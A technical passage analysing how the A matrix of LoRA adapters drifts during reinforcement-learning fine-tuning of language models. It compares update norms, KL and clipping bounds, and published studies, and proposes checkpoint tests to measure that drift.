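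In Yin and colleagues' plots, the full fine-tuning update is spread evenly over the whole spectrum. MiLoRA starts A in the weakest singular directions of W0, but they describe a sharp spike at the strongest ones after training. If the horizontal axis shows these directions, as their interpretation assumes, the spike would be direct evidence that A turned during reinforcement learning. MiLoRA's A0 is exactly orthogonal to the strongest input directions, so changing B alone could not have put the update there.

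But the plot would also show a spike at the left if its axis showed the update's own singular values, because a rank-32 update has only 32 nonzero ones. The run also ended in collapse, so if A did turn, it was hardly towards directions that raised the reward. Zhang and colleagues found MiLoRA's update in the bottom directions, but their runs were about half as long and used a decaying learning rate, so the two observations could both be correct.

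### How large an update the task needs

The rank-1 case has a consequence that doesn't involve time. Suppose the task needs a weight change of size M along uvᵀ, so that s(a·v)(b·u) has to reach M. Gradient flow keeps (a·v)² − (b·u)² constant at its small starting value, so once M is large enough, a·v and b·u are both close to √(M/s). With the default initialisation, where a0 has a squared length of 1/3, a comes within 45° of v when

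M ≈ s/3.

If the model solves the task with a smaller change, the signal fades and a stops turning, however long the run continues.

The update norms from *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* give a rough estimate of M. The table applies the formula to a layer with 4,096 inputs, treating each norm as the change needed along a single direction. The starting angle is 89.1°.

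| Training method (full fine-tuning) | Average update norm | Final angle, s = 1 | Final angle, s = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 0.01 | 80° | 88° |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.79 | 33° | 75° |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 26° | 70° |
| SFT | 10.75 | 10° | 45° |

Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The last column corresponds to α = 32 at rank 1. At higher ranks with the same α, the same fraction of A's squared length ends up along v, because the effects of more rows and a smaller s cancel.

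On these figures, reward training would leave A much closer to A0 than supervised training does. The reason would be the size of the update, not the number of bits in the reward. Treating the whole norm as one direction is reasonable for DAPO, because the model still performed well when the study put the whole norm into one component. It is much less reasonable for SFT, because the same operation ruined the model. A supervised update spread over many directions would turn A less towards any one of them.

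The DAPO norm looks suspiciously small. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it means a typical change of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ per entry, less than three full steps at the learning rate of 10⁻⁶ used in the study's own runs. Steps of random sign would normally exceed that within about ten updates. Training used 16-bit numbers, so rounding may have removed many of the changes. The norms are also reported inconsistently. According to the main text, the supervised norms are one to two orders of magnitude larger than the reinforcement learning norms, but the figures in the appendix differ by three orders of magnitude. If the true norm were 0.1, the angles for DAPO would be 61° and 84°.

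The methods in the table also differ in starting model, data and training length, and the study's supervised run used ten times the learning rate of its reinforcement-learning runs. On-policy distillation's update norm is over a hundred times DAPO's, so training on the model's own answers doesn't by itself keep updates tiny.

All of this assumes gradient flow. Under Adam, a small M limits how much A's movement affects the output, but it does not limit how far A moves.

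### What limits the signal

The gradient signal weakens as the model's success rate rises above 50%. In the simplest case, the probability p of a correct answer is a logistic function of one score. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to that score is p(1 − p). GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so for large groups the gradient becomes √(p(1 − p)), which falls from 0.5 at a 50% success rate to 0.3 at 90% and 0.1 at 99%.

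Adam compensates for the smaller average gradient but not for the lower signal-to-noise ratio. A long run on a fixed set of problems can therefore spend most of its steps moving A mostly at random. Skipping groups with uniform rewards, as DAPO does, helps as long as the data still contains problems that the model solves only sometimes. The remaining problems are also harder and may favour different input directions than the early ones did.

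Clipping limits how much a token's probability changes in each batch, but these changes can compound over a run. With the usual band of 1 ± 0.2, the probability can rise by a factor of 1.2 before the incentive to raise it disappears. The next batch starts again from a ratio of 1, so at that pace a token could go from a probability of 0.1% to 90% in 38 batches.

A limit on the KL divergence per step works in much the same way. For a small weight change δ, the KL divergence between the old and the new policy is approximately ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the policy is to each combination of weights. If the divergence is at most K, and F has no eigenvalue below μ in the directions of the step, then

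‖δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ).

After T steps, this allows a total change of up to T√(2K/μ), which grows without limit as the run continues.

The bound is weaker still for A. When B is zero, changing A doesn't change the policy at all, so μ is zero for those directions and the formula gives no limit. While B is small, large changes in A add very little KL. At any stage of the run, changes that rotate A and B together and leave BA unchanged add no KL. A KL limit therefore constrains the product BA and tends to keep B small, but it allows A to drift.

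A penalty on the distance from a fixed reference model applies to the whole run, but the usual coefficients make it loose. With raw rewards of 0 and 1 and a coefficient β, the penalty outweighs any possible gain in reward only once the KL divergence exceeds 1/β. This threshold is 20 for β = 0.05 and 1,000 for β = 0.001, the value the full fine-tuning study used for GRPO. GRPO rescales rewards, which shifts these thresholds somewhat. Neither Yin and colleagues nor Kazakov and Javat used such a penalty.

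Low rank might restrain the policy by itself. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, derive an upper bound on the KL divergence that grows with rank. They analyse a single layer with sigmoid outputs under plain gradient descent. With k inputs, the bound is μ e^μ, where μ now stands for

μ(r) = √(rk) (‖B0‖ ‖A_t − A0‖ + ‖A0‖ ‖B_t − B0‖)

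and all norms are spectral.

The theorem assumes that B0 is random. With LoRA's usual B0 = 0, the first term disappears and the bound no longer depends on the movement of A. The factor √r, which Rottman and colleagues identify as the mechanism, appears only because they bound a matrix-vector product with the Frobenius norm. The spectral norm gives a tighter bound without √r.

Rottman and colleagues' final formula depends on the learning rate and the number of steps t, and grows faster than exponentially in t. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and outputs and their settings of 300 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, its exponent can reach about 650 at rank 4 and 930 at rank 128. The measured divergences are mostly below 1. They present the theorem as a heuristic that becomes vacuous once the policy has moved far, so it gives no reason to expect A to stay near its initial value in a long run.

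They trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K at ranks from 4 to 128, with one seed each. The KL divergence from the original model grew with rank and was about ten times larger at ranks 64 and above than at ranks up to 16. Accuracy barely changed with rank. For example, without a KL penalty, the Qwen model scored 75.97% on GSM8K at rank 4 and 77.56% at rank 128.

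In a separate comparison using Gemma, a rank-16 adapter stayed about ten times closer to the original policy than full fine-tuning did, with or without the penalty. Without the penalty, the reward under full fine-tuning fell to zero. If both methods used the same learning rate, the comparison is biased in the adapter's favour, because LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

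The scaling may also explain part of the increase with rank. When α/r is the same at every rank, Adam's first step changes the layer's output in proportion to r, and the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of that change.

In the Qwen model's layers with 2,048 inputs, A could drift by at most 0.12 during these runs. A was therefore nearly frozen at every rank, and the KL divergence grew mainly because B could use 128 random input directions instead of 4.

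### What counts as a long run

The largest possible drift is a better measure of whether A had time to turn than the number of steps alone. It equals the sum of the learning rates over all steps, divided by init_A. The figures below assume the default initialisation and one optimiser update per step.

| Run | Steps | Learning rate | Layer inputs | Largest possible drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rottman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 300 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,048 | 0.12 |
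| Kazakov and Javat, Qwen3-8B | 674 | 10⁻⁵, decaying | 4,096 | 0.42 |
| Yin and colleagues, 1.5B model | 1,024 | 10⁻⁵ | 1,536 | 0.70 |
| Yin and colleagues, 7B model | 8,192 | 10⁻⁵ | 3,584 | 8.5 |

A rank-1 adapter needs a drift of 1 to 1.9 to come within 45° of v, depending on how evenly v's entries are spread. Only the last run could have drifted that far. In the run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, perfectly consistent gradients would have brought a random row to about 63° from a normally distributed v. Higher ranks need less drift. At rank 32, which Yin and colleagues used, a drift of 0.18 along v recovers half of the needed change when inputs vary equally in all directions. This is about a third of the drift that 1,024 steps allow along v, so A could have turned usefully in this run if the gradients were fairly consistent.

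The 7B run made eight times as many updates as the 1.5B run, but its batches were a quarter of the size, so it processed only twice as many answers. The smaller batches also make the standard deviation of the gradient noise about twice as large. When noise dominates, the systematic movement of A is therefore about four times as large as in a 1,024-step run with the larger batches, rather than eight times.

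A row of A would come within 45° of a persistent direction in those 8,192 steps if the gradient's mean were at least 12% of its standard deviation. With pure noise, the drift would be only about 0.09. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400-step run shows that reinforcement learning can remain useful for this long, but that run did not use an adapter.

Long runs also risk collapse, although Kazakov and Javat's failures at high rank don't look like late collapses. With batches of 64, their LoRA runs had failed at ranks 128 and 256 after 674 steps, but not at rank 64. Batches of 256 left only 168 steps, and the training curves for ranks 64, 128 and 256 all stayed near zero throughout. These adapters never started learning, so there is no reason to think A turned in a harmful direction after a period of progress.

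The late collapse in Kazakov and Javat's study happened to QuanTA, an adapter built from small tensors that has no A. With a constant learning rate on the MATH dataset, its reward peaked near step 200 and fell almost to zero by step 280. Kazakov and Javat report that constant rates made all methods collapse at their usual batch size, and that warmup followed by a decaying rate prevented this. Such a schedule also reduces how far A can move, in their case to about 57% of the distance a constant rate would allow. Yin and colleagues used a constant rate for 8,192 steps without a collapse, but they started from a model that could already reason, while Kazakov and Javat started from a base model.

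### What the PeRL checkpoints could show

Yin and colleagues' paper links to their training code, PeRL, and to checkpoints on Hugging Face. An adapter file that keeps A and B separate would allow a first estimate of drift, even without A0. With PEFT's default initialisation, any entry of A clearly outside the range from −1/√d_in to 1/√d_in must have moved. If the changes follow a normal distribution and don't depend on the starting values, the fraction of entries outside this range is about 0.23 times the drift. In a rank-32 adapter with 1,536 inputs, a drift of 0.02 would put about 230 of A's 49,152 entries outside the range, and a drift of 0.70 would put about 7,900 outside.

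For the smaller model, A0 may be recoverable from the LoRA-FA run, whose final A is still its A0. If the LoRA run used the same random seed and created its layers in the same order, it started from the same A0, and subtracting the LoRA-FA run's A from the LoRA run's final A gives the full change. The cosine between these two matrices can show whether the runs shared A0. In layers with 1,536 inputs, it would be at least 0.8 if they did and close to zero if they didn't.

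Measuring drift over time requires adapters saved at several points in the run. When the number of steps quadruples, random drift doubles and consistent drift quadruples. A more direct test compares the change in A over one stretch of training with the change over the next. The cosine between the two changes is clearly positive if the reward keeps moving A in the same direction, and near zero if A only moves randomly. The 7B run is the better candidate because its largest possible drift is about 90 times the drift expected from noise.

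The gradient always pulls A towards inputs with large activations, so even a large and consistent drift wouldn't show that its direction depends on the reward. To test whether it does, one could sample new answers, compute the reward gradient G for each layer, and measure how much of A − A0 lies along G's leading right singular vectors. The control would repeat this with the rewards shuffled among the answers to each prompt. If A − A0 overlaps more with the true gradient than with the shuffled one, the extra overlap reflects the reward and not just the inputs.
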